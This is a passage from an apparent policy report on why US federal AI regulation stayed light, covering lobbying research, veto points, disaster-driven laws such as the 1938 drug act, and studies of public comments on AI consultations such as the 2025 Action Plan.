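The argument about China assumes that the United States has a narrow lead, that regulation would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, and that the leading country will influence how the rest of the world uses AI. In June 2026 Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Cruz fears that a Chinese victory in the AI race would bring "surveillance and coercion".

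Kratsios told the Senate that the United States had a comfortable lead in 2020 but that the gap had closed significantly by 2024. These dates weaken his argument because Biden's reporting requirement began only in late 2023. It also never stopped a release, so federal regulation of frontier models can hardly explain how China caught up. China also regulates its own developers, many of whom have had to pass a government security assessment since August 2023 before offering a chatbot to the public.

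Defenders of light regulation can answer that a smaller lead leaves less room for mistakes. A longer review would use up more of that lead. An early draft of Trump's June 2026 order gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order gave it up to 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. If every developer had to wait the full 90 days, that would use up between a third and a half of the lead that Sacks described, compared with between a ninth and a sixth for a 30-day wait.

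In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He worries about a delay that grows. If developers submitted models faster than officials could test them, each model would wait longer than the one before. A fixed delay wouldn't accumulate, because a developer could train its next model while officials tested the last one. But the length of the queue would depend on how many testers the government hired, so Sacks's worry is also a reason to give the testing centre more money.

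### Powers that the next president could abuse

An agency with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block models whose answers the president dislikes. In November 2026, after Democrats won control of Congress, Sacks predicted that they would create a federal department to approve frontier models. He argued that its officials would delay releases until companies dealt with what the officials considered disinformation, and that the result would be a "surveillance and censorship state" (Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026)).

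*Law Proofing the Future* uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study in a broader argument about selective enforcement. Congress passed the law in 1986 to deal with hacking. In 2008 prosecutors used it against a woman who had helped create a fake MySpace profile, on the theory that breaking a website's terms of service was unauthorised access. A judge threw out her conviction, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021.

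Some civil-society groups share the concern. CyberScoop reported that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw "deeply concerning implications" in mandatory licensing and praised the June order for trying to avoid it. Jain also warned that Trump might use even a voluntary programme to punish companies for political reasons.

Events that month supported Jain's warning and weakened Sacks's argument. Without any new law, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI executives who had supported deregulation considered this ad hoc approach worse than anything Biden had proposed. Michael has since said that the government can use export controls on AI companies that don't cooperate.

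Presidents therefore already have some of the power that Sacks fears. A statute could limit it by defining which models count as dangerous, requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. But it could also make blocking models routine, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Whether the risk is greater with a statute or without one depends on how Congress writes it and on how much a president would dare to do in its absence.

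### The 1997 framework for electronic commerce

The precedent that defenders of light regulation cite most often comes from a Democratic president. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, when online shopping was new and many people hesitated to type a card number into a website. The framework had five principles:

- The private sector should lead.
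- Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
- Where the law has to step in, it should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
- Governments should recognise that the Internet differs from telephones and television.
- The same principles should apply across borders.

Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). The framework put no duties on companies. Clinton directed federal agency heads to follow its principles in any future action on electronic commerce, as the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records. The administration also opposed new taxes on Internet sales and asked other countries not to put tariffs on digital goods. In 1998, members of the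 World Trade Organization agreed to a temporary ban on such tariffs.

Online trade totalled less than $10 billion when Clinton's working group began around 1996, and by 1999 forecasters expected it to pass $1 trillion within a few years, according to the U.S. Government Working Group on Electronic Commerce's *Towards Digital eQuality* (1999). R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* gives Clinton's policy much of the credit for 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies being American. It recommends the same approach to AI, with no new licensing schemes and the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a new product. Rinehart's *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (2024) also counts the framework among Clinton's successes.

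This evidence is suggestive at best, because the United States also had abundant venture capital, strong universities and a very large market with one shared language. The framework acknowledged that the government had helped pay for the Internet's early development. Congress had also passed a new law in 1996 that shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, which gave them more protection than a newspaper had.

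Clinton's policy was also less hands-off than its reputation suggests. His officials wrote that if industry failed to protect privacy, "we will reevaluate this policy". They warned that the government might have to act on children's data, and Congress passed a law on it in 1998. Two years later, a majority of the Federal Trade Commission concluded that companies' voluntary privacy efforts had fallen short and asked Congress for a general law, but Congress did not pass one. Safety groups could reasonably cite this as a warning that temporary restraint can become permanent.

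Critics think social media is the better comparison. Gold reported that Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, said the White House's March 2026 plan for AI legislation repeated the lack of regulation that social media had enjoyed. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites polling in which only 3% of social media users said they trusted the information they saw there, and 53% thought social media had a negative effect on others like them. These figures show discontent, but they don't show that an earlier law would have prevented it. R Street admits that Magaziner was too optimistic about the Internet spreading democracy and defeating censorship, but doesn't think regulation would have solved these problems.

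Both comparisons may also understate how frontier AI differs. An online shop in 1997 could cheat its customers, and the government could close it down afterwards. Waiting to see what goes wrong is sensible for mistakes of that size, but safety groups fear that frontier AI could cause harm that nobody could undo.

### Europe's postponement

Unlike the United States, the European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In July 2026 an amendment delayed these duties until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028.

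Defenders of light regulation see the EU's decision to delay some AI duties as confirmation that lawmakers acted too soon. Companies spent money preparing for a deadline that was postponed weeks before it arrived. Supporters of regulation point out that the EU did not repeal the duties, and that the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images. The delay also did not affect the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and are closer to what American safety groups want. The postponement is therefore good evidence against setting deadlines before standards exist, but weak evidence against safety rules for frontier models.

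### Did officials weigh the alternatives?

Light regulation could be a considered choice and still be a mistake. To show that the choice was considered, its defenders need published reasons, a record of the options officials compared, and answers to the main objections.

Clinton's officials did well on all three. Eighteen agencies worked on the framework, and an early version went online for public comment in December 1996, according to the Clinton White House. The final version gave reasons for restraint on each subject and named some conditions under which the government would change its position. However, the law-firm newsletter mentions input from businesses and trade associations but not from consumer groups.

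Trump's officials have published many reasons for regulating AI lightly. The June 2026 order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" because it could slow innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. But many safety groups ask for milder measures, such as compulsory audits or incident reports, and arguments against licensing don't show what is wrong with those.

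Officials had other options to consider. In the 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, proposed mandatory outside audits of the most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. A bipartisan House task force had also published 89 recommendations in December 2024, and its co-chair, Jay Obernolte, thought many of them matched the Action Plan.

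A fuller record may come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 and which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the group's conclusion was already decided. If its report compares audits, liability and licensing and explains why officials prefer one of them, it would be much better evidence of a considered choice than more speeches about China.

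White House officials debated AI regulation in 2026. Chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others met almost daily for months to discuss AI risks and possible safeguards, Hindustan Times reported. Some of them looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, since his venture firm had sold only some of its AI investments. A financial interest in a policy doesn't make an official wrong about it, but his colleagues' suspicion suggests they didn't find his arguments sufficient.

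The way Trump dropped the planned testing order in May is harder to reconcile with a considered choice. White House staff had spent months negotiating it, and he scrapped it after a last-minute call from Sacks that surprised Wiles and Bessent. They later persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version. Sacks may have had good reasons, but the officials who disagreed with him had no chance to respond before Trump acted.

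## The view that institutions and crises matter more than advocacy

Many political scientists would attribute light federal AI regulation to the difficulty of passing a federal law on any subject, rather than to whom officials listened to. In their view, the United States would have few binding rules for AI developers no matter which side had the better lobbyists, and this would probably not change until a disaster or scandal pushed Congress to act.

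### Why most bills die

A bill to regulate AI developers normally has to pass a committee and a full vote in each chamber of Congress, and both chambers have to agree on the same text. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Political scientists call these stages veto points, because whoever controls one can stop the bill. Since a bill has to get through all of them, one with an 80% chance at each of six independent stages would have about a 26% chance of becoming law.

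Even a landslide doesn't remove these obstacles. After the November 2026 elections, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' coming majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. That leaves the Democrats four votes short of 60 in the Senate and well short of the votes needed to override a Trump veto.

Congress also has little time, so a bill with few opponents can fail because other business is more urgent. Sponsors therefore try to attach their bills to ones that Congress has to pass, especially the annual defence bill, which is how the National AI Initiative Act became law. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, described senators trying this for a bill that would help victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms. Another bill, on AI-generated sexual images, had passed the Senate in January, but the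 House had still not taken it up by mid-November.

AI also touches on commerce, crime, defence and science, so several committees can claim it. Some Democrats wanted a special panel for all of AI, but incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

Agencies can't fill the gap without authority from Congress, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about what counts as authority. In 2022 it ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation to decide questions of major economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. No statute clearly lets an agency license frontier models, so an agency that tried would probably lose in court.

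### What lobbying buys

The best evidence for this view is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). Most accounts of lobbying concentrate on spectacular successes, so the researchers set out to find what usually happens. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from normal trade relations with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

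Usually nothing happened. Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four.

Money was a poor guide to who won. For each resource, the researchers checked how often the side that had more of it got the outcome it wanted:

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Allies at middle levels of government | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
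| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Spending on lobbying | 52% | 64 |
| Business wealth | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |

None of these results was statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues report that, overall, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

One reason is that rich groups often work alongside poor ones, and everyone on a side wins or loses together. A big campaign also tends to provoke a big campaign against it. *Lobbying and Policy Change* cites a study that found the US Chamber of Commerce, which has more AI lobbyists than any other organization, was largely unable to get what it wanted. Issues that unite all businesses tend to unite their opponents too. Businesses beat unions on nine of the eleven issues where the two were opposed, but won only nine of sixteen against coalitions that included citizens'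 groups.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that, once they accounted for what government officials wanted, a side with more resources than its opponents still had a modest advantage, mainly in the first two years. They also point out that existing policy may already reflect what the rich won in earlier fights. That explanation fits student loans, their own example, better than frontier AI. When ChatGPT appeared, there had been almost no earlier fights, and everyone started from having no federal rules. But a stalemate from that starting point still favors companies that want no rules, because they need to win at only one veto point to block any.

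The president mattered much more than money in determining whether policy changed. The researchers estimated that advocates of a change had a 24% chance of getting it within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. A president can sometimes act without Congress. Drug companies opposed a provision on licensing AIDS drugs for use in Africa, and Congress dropped it, but President Clinton put it in place by executive order.

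The study's interviews took place before super PACs existed. It also probably undercounts issues that only an agency or a court dealt with, so it is a better guide to Congress than to the rest of the government.

### Whose preferences count

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is more pessimistic about money. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study used 1,779 questions from national surveys dated 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and Page compared the views of people on middle incomes, people near the top tenth by income and a set of powerful interest groups, then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

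Gilens and Page found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none. The government made about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four fifths supported. Middle-income support made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the other groups. Even so, more than half the time the affluent did not get a change they overwhelmingly wanted, which fits Baumgartner's account of a system that resists change from any direction.

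The finding became famous as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, but several political scientists disputed it. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tends to underestimate ordinary citizens' influence, and that the model explains very little of the variation in outcomes. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine tenths of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 53% and the middle class 47%. Peter Enns added that support in the two groups rises and falls together from one issue to the next, so policy can follow middle-class opinion even if officials listen only to the rich. Gilens and Page replied that this would be democracy by coincidence. That is a fair point about power, but in making it they also concede that most people often get the policy they want.

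The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the two studies. It suggests that the positions of a few entrenched groups affect policy, while the total resources on each side largely cancel out. If that is right, the number of AI lobbyists, which Public Citizen put at 3,570, matters less than the positions of perhaps a dozen organisations. Few of the independent safety groups are old or large enough to be among them.

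### How change happens when it does

In a 1984 book about how issues reach the government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately. Experts may spend years refining a proposal that no politician needs, while the public worries about a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Occasionally an accident or an election brings the three together and opens what Kingdon called a policy window. The window soon closes, so it usually benefits people who already have a proposal written and know whom to give it to.

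Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applied Kingdon's theory to 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The documents contained very little discussion of events or indicators that raised social and ethical concerns. On Kingdon's theory, the early years were quiet because officials did not yet see much of a problem to solve.

Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a related theory called punctuated equilibrium, named after the idea in biology that species change little for long periods and then change fast. In their theory, policy resists small pressures until enough pressure builds up to cause a large change. Leaders who have set aside other business to reopen an issue have little reason to settle for a minor adjustment. In the lobbying study, policy changed on 40 issues, significantly on 27 and modestly on 13. If policy normally moved in small steps, most of those changes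 should have been modest.

### Drug safety in 1937

American drug law is the classic example of legislation produced by a disaster. By the 1930s the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was widely known to be obsolete, but a bill to replace it had been stalled in Congress for years. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how, in 1937, a Tennessee company called S.E. Massengill wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, because the law didn't require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

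The FDA sent out almost all its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered most of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to act.

Mothers of the victims wrote to President Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to ACSH, a science advocacy group. Roosevelt signed the new act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The disaster freed the stalled bill and also led Congress to add a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress again passed a drug bill that was already pending.

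Advocates still had a role in this history. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was already pressing for a stronger law and used the deaths to argue for it. But he and his allies had been making their case for years, and it took the poisonings to get the bill passed.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now commonly explain new regulation by crises and scandals, as an alternative to capture theory. The better way to test this explanation is to start with scandals and count the laws that followed, because anyone who starts with the laws that passed can easily find disasters that came before them.

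### Privacy and social media

Privacy law does badly on that test. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The next year it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg for hours. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law.

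Congress came closest to passing a federal data privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bipartisan bill 53 to 2, but House leaders never brought it to a vote. The parties disagreed, and still do, about whether federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the latest attempt, a House Republican bill that would override state laws on the same matters and leave enforcement to officials. Both parties agreed that the bill was friendly to business. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the committee that its limits on collecting data were weaker than those in earlier bipartisan bills.

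States passed consumer privacy laws while Congress argued, and by December 2026 there were 24, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, a few months after a former Facebook employee leaked research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117 (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). The package left out the Senate bill's "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms when designing their products. The Senate sponsors called the House bill "dead", according to Mondaq's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate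 Showdown Looms* (2026).

The sponsors then tried to pass the Senate version on 30 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul did, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The states had meanwhile negotiated a settlement with Meta worth up to about $17 billion, with restrictions on how minors use its platforms. Their attorneys general were among those asking Congress to act.

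Industry lobbying surely helped to stop some of these bills, so the capture theory can explain much of this history too. But the institutional account better fits the lack of a single national privacy law, which many large companies have wanted for years, mainly to escape differing state laws.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act did pass. It dealt with one specific harm, most of its supporters agreed on the text, and the First Lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it. Its passage with her support fits Baumgartner's finding about the influence of the White House.

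It is harder to explain why poisoned medicine led to a strict law and a decade of scandals about personal data did not. The elixir killed identifiable people within weeks, and both the cause and the remedy were obvious. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and the remedy could restrict speech. Among possible AI disasters, a model helping someone release a pathogen would be more like the elixir, while a slow loss of human control over important decisions would be more like social media.

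### What this predicts for AI

Applied to AI, the account predicts years of hearings and bills without a general law on frontier models, and then perhaps a sweeping law within months of a disaster. *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025), from the safety group Center for AI Policy, describes the first half of this pattern as a familiar cycle in which federal technology bills stall in committee after numerous hearings while other countries and the states move ahead.

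If this view is right, we would expect presidents to act sooner than Congress, because an executive order avoids most of the veto points, but their measures to be easier to undo. Biden's reporting requirement fits this pattern well, and RAND had already proposed the requirement's main threshold when the White House wrote the order. On this view, advocates matter much more for having a usable text ready when officials suddenly want one than for persuading officials to want it.

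On this view, strategy depends largely on timing. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argues that the 2022 policy window opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared, so advocates proposed rules for technology that did not yet exist. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advises them to prepare for a window just after the 2026 midterms and to get something passed before the next primaries close it.

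Anthropic's Mythos model and the hacking incidents of summer 2026 look like the kind of shocks the theory requires. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were floating proposals by September. The lack of a statute by early December is weak evidence against the theory, because the 1938 act took longer than that even with a bill already waiting. In *How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules*, Grande (2026) expected old obstacles to threaten the most ambitious bills in the new Congress too.

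### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory that predicts long periods of little change and occasional sudden change is hard to refute. Its supporters could explain inaction by Congress in 2027 by pointing to veto points, or a new licensing law by pointing to a policy window. They can also decide afterwards what counted as a shock. Cambridge Analytica looked like one in 2018, and it seems too small now only because no federal law followed.

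Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that political science gives little indication of which side will win if policy does change. Their theory predicts that, across many issues, policy will mostly stay the same and large changes will outnumber small ones. Researchers can test this on another hundred issues, but almost any outcome on a single issue such as AI would be compatible with the theory.

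The theory also explains Congress better than it explains the White House. Biden imposed a duty on frontier developers and Trump removed it, though both worked under the same Constitution and the same Defense Production Act, so veto points can't explain the difference. If the president's position matters as much as the lobbying study found, we still need to explain how presidents come to hold it, which brings back the arguments about companies, safety groups and sincere conviction.

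A fairer test would set out the theory's predictions in advance. For example, supporters could predict now that if an AI accident kills at least 100 Americans and nobody seriously disputes the cause, Congress will pass a binding statute within two years, drawing mostly on bills that already existed. It would cast serious doubt on the theory if such an accident happened and Congress passed nothing, or if Congress passed a strict law in a quiet year after a long campaign by safety groups.

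## Whether written comments change federal AI policy

Written comments leave a better record than most kinds of advocacy. Researchers can't sit in on private meetings, but they can compare what thousands of people and organisations asked for in their comments with what the government later published. If industry sets AI policy, the final documents should contain many of the companies' requests and few that only nonprofits made.

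Political scientists have studied comments on ordinary federal rules, such as those on air pollution and road safety, for decades. Research on AI consultations is newer and scarcer, and it mostly covers requests for information, where agencies have no general duty to respond to the comments they receive.

### Comments on ordinary federal rules

The best-known finding comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

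This doesn't necessarily mean that businesses captured the agencies. The cost of complying with a rule often falls on one industry, so its members know the subject well and have a strong reason to write. Agency staff, many of them technical specialists, pay more attention to data than to moral or personal arguments. Susan Yackee's review of the field, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), describes a later study of 36 transport rules. Businesses took part at high rates and seemed to influence some of the rules, but they did not dominate. Comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent this by giving the department other sources of information.

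Scholars also disagree about how much comments matter. Some have found that agencies rarely make major changes after publishing a proposal. Yackee thinks lobbying can work both before and after publication, and that early lobbying can stop an unwanted proposal from appearing. A nonprofit that waits for an official invitation to comment may therefore be late.

A citation by an agency is also weak evidence that a comment changed policy. Tran and colleagues found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping the policy they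 wanted.

Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* is a little more encouraging. On rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when the comment addressed the rule's substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

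Even a change that a commenter requested may have had another cause. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency into more than 12,000 obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. They used a language model to match comments to each obligation and checked samples by hand. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the others. But within any single rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rules may both attract more comments and need more rewriting.

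Most of the revisions changed obligations that no commenter had addressed. An agency that rewrites half its proposal regardless of the comments will often end up closer to what some commenter asked for. Fan and Yao also found that obligations that commenters opposed were no more likely to change than those they supported. Their sample came from one agency and favoured rules that drew a lot of attention, so other agencies may behave differently.

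This has hardly been tested in frontier AI policy. The Commerce Department never finished its 2024 rule on quarterly reports from developers, so it never had to answer the comments on it. It was also taking comments on Biden's wider limits on chip exports until 15 May 2025, but Trump's officials announced two days before the deadline that they were rescinding those limits.

### The 2024 consultation on open model weights

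Biden's October 2023 order also asked for advice on models whose weights anyone can download. Open weights let start-ups and researchers adapt a powerful model without training their own, but the developer can't take the model back if someone strips out its safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information technology, had the job of consulting the public.

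The agency asked 52 questions, and the consultation closed on 27 March 2024 after about five weeks. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* counts 332 comments. Aaronson removed duplicates and found 326, with individuals sending nearly three quarters of them:

| Who commented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and university or research groups | 25 | 8% |
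| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Many of the individuals worked in computing, teaching or the arts and had a direct stake in the outcome. About a third were anonymous. Most people answered only one or two questions, and some seemed confused by them. The mix of respondents differs a lot between countries. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that individuals sent 36% of the responses to an Australian AI consultation, firms 24% and nonprofits 14%. It attributes such differences partly to how each government publicised its request.

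Aaronson judged the consultation on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The scale has five levels, and the public has more power at each one:

| Level | What officials do | Aaronson's verdict on NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain the issue | Did this |
| Consult | Ask for people's views | Did this |
| Involve | Work with the public throughout the process | Did little |
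| Collaborate | Develop the options together with the public | Did little |
| Empower | Let the public make the decision | Did little |

The scale measures how officials treat people, so a group can score badly on it and still get the policy it wants. The top level also isn't a sensible goal for every decision. Few people would want a public vote on whether a model's weights could help someone build a biological weapon. But the association also expects officials to tell participants how their input affected the decision, and NTIA did worst at this. Its final report, in July 2024, barely referred to the comments. When Aaronson tried to ask why, the agency scheduled a conversation for October and then cancelled it.

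Most commenters nevertheless got roughly what they wanted. They mostly supported open models, though many also listed risks. NTIA's report recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights, according to the agency's summary (NTIA 2024). Civil-society groups that favoured openness welcomed the report. The Open Technology Institute, for example, praised it for recognising that open models benefit competition, research and public safety. The position also outlasted the Biden administration, as Trump's AI Action Plan encourages open models too.

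It is harder to say whether the comments influenced the outcome. In December 2023 Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, said the aim was to get the most value from open-source AI while minimising harm, which already leans towards openness. Many technology companies wanted the same thing. The best evidence that officials were listening is a speech Davidson gave six days before the deadline. He said NTIA had already learned to focus on "marginal or differential risks", meaning the extra danger an open model creates beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. The final report used that approach. But researchers had been promoting the idea in published papers that winter, so officials could have picked it up there rather than from the comments.

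The comments, which mostly favoured open-sourcing, were also a poor guide to public opinion. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules. After a short description of both sides' arguments, 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know.

NTIA has given other commenters more attention. In 2023 it asked how to hold AI developers accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. Its March 2024 report discusses them at length and recommends that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. No such requirement for frontier developers followed, so the commenters NTIA quoted most in 2024 ended up getting less than those it hardly mentioned.

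Individual commenters asked for somewhat different things than the safety groups did. Imbue, an AI company, read the individual comments on accountability and found them overwhelmingly negative. The commenters were much more worried about jobs and copyright than about discrimination or systems that people can't control.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The largest federal consultation on general AI policy ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025. The White House asked for ideas for the AI plan Trump had ordered in January. Mintz (2025), a law firm, reported an early count of 8,755 comments, and NITRD later published 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

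The administration had already made some of the main decisions. Trump's order had set global dominance as the goal, and the administration said in its request for comments that the plan should avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Tech Brew (2025) noted that Vice President JD Vance had also made clear that the White House wanted to back away from "hand-wringing about safety". Officials would have had to change their minds to accept a proposal for licensing, whereas a proposal for faster power plant permits would help them do what they already intended.

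Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to classify every published response. The model assigned each commenter to "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and gave most comments two labels from a list of six outlooks:

- accelerationists, who want speed and less regulation
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability
- open AI innovators, who want open models and data
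- safety advocates, who worry about long-term and catastrophic risks
- public interest AI, which stresses rights and public welfare
- national security hawks, who see AI as a strategic asset

In an initial trial, two models agreed on about 99% of the commenter types and 85% of the outlooks, so the researchers used the cheaper one for the full set. They corrected some errors by hand and read 45 submissions closely.

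Among the companies, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM wrote more about trust and documentation but preferred voluntary standards to mandates. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to rules. Anthropic was the main exception, arguing that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if AI systems proved to pose them. Most companies wanted federal law to override differing state laws. The advocacy groups in the sample were more likely to ask for enforceable duties, such as the regular bias audits that the Leadership Conference wanted.

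These close readings are more useful than the totals. The final dataset had 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from "Civil Society", after the model discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. "Civil Society" includes individuals, governments, universities, every trade association, including the US Chamber of Commerce, and any large company outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo or JPMorgan Chase. The category's results mostly describe private citizens and provide little evidence about organised nonprofits.

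The labels have problems too. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. The instructions also told the model to label any commenter who emphasised American leadership in international competition a national security hawk. Since the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, a company that wanted deregulation had good reason to mention competition with China, and could have been labelled a hawk for doing so. One example of a discarded comment said that AI had no place in America's future, which is a policy position.

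The responses came from people who chose to write, so even a collection this large isn't the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call it. Their paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it can't show whether respondents got what they wanted.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the submissions with the finished plan. It used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, to identify what each type of commenter wrote about. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effects on life, while other commenters wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

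Shared topics are weak evidence of influence, though they fit the view that industry sets the policy. Letters asking for tighter and for looser export controls are about the same topic, and a safety group that wanted the government to test models for weapons knowledge would also be writing about security. The administration had chosen development and security as its themes before anybody replied. The submissions Just Security reviewed, from businesses and research organisations, converged on energy, state laws, export controls and AI adoption, all of which the White House was already working on.

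Copyright is a better test, because commenters wanted opposite things. Among the responses that got only one label, Carvão and colleagues found many that described AI training as theft of creative work. OpenAI and Google wanted the freedom to train on copyrighted material. The plan doesn't mention copyright, so the companies didn't get their request into it. But Trump sided with them against the artists the day he released the plan, saying that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they learned from.

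### What the plan took from the safety groups

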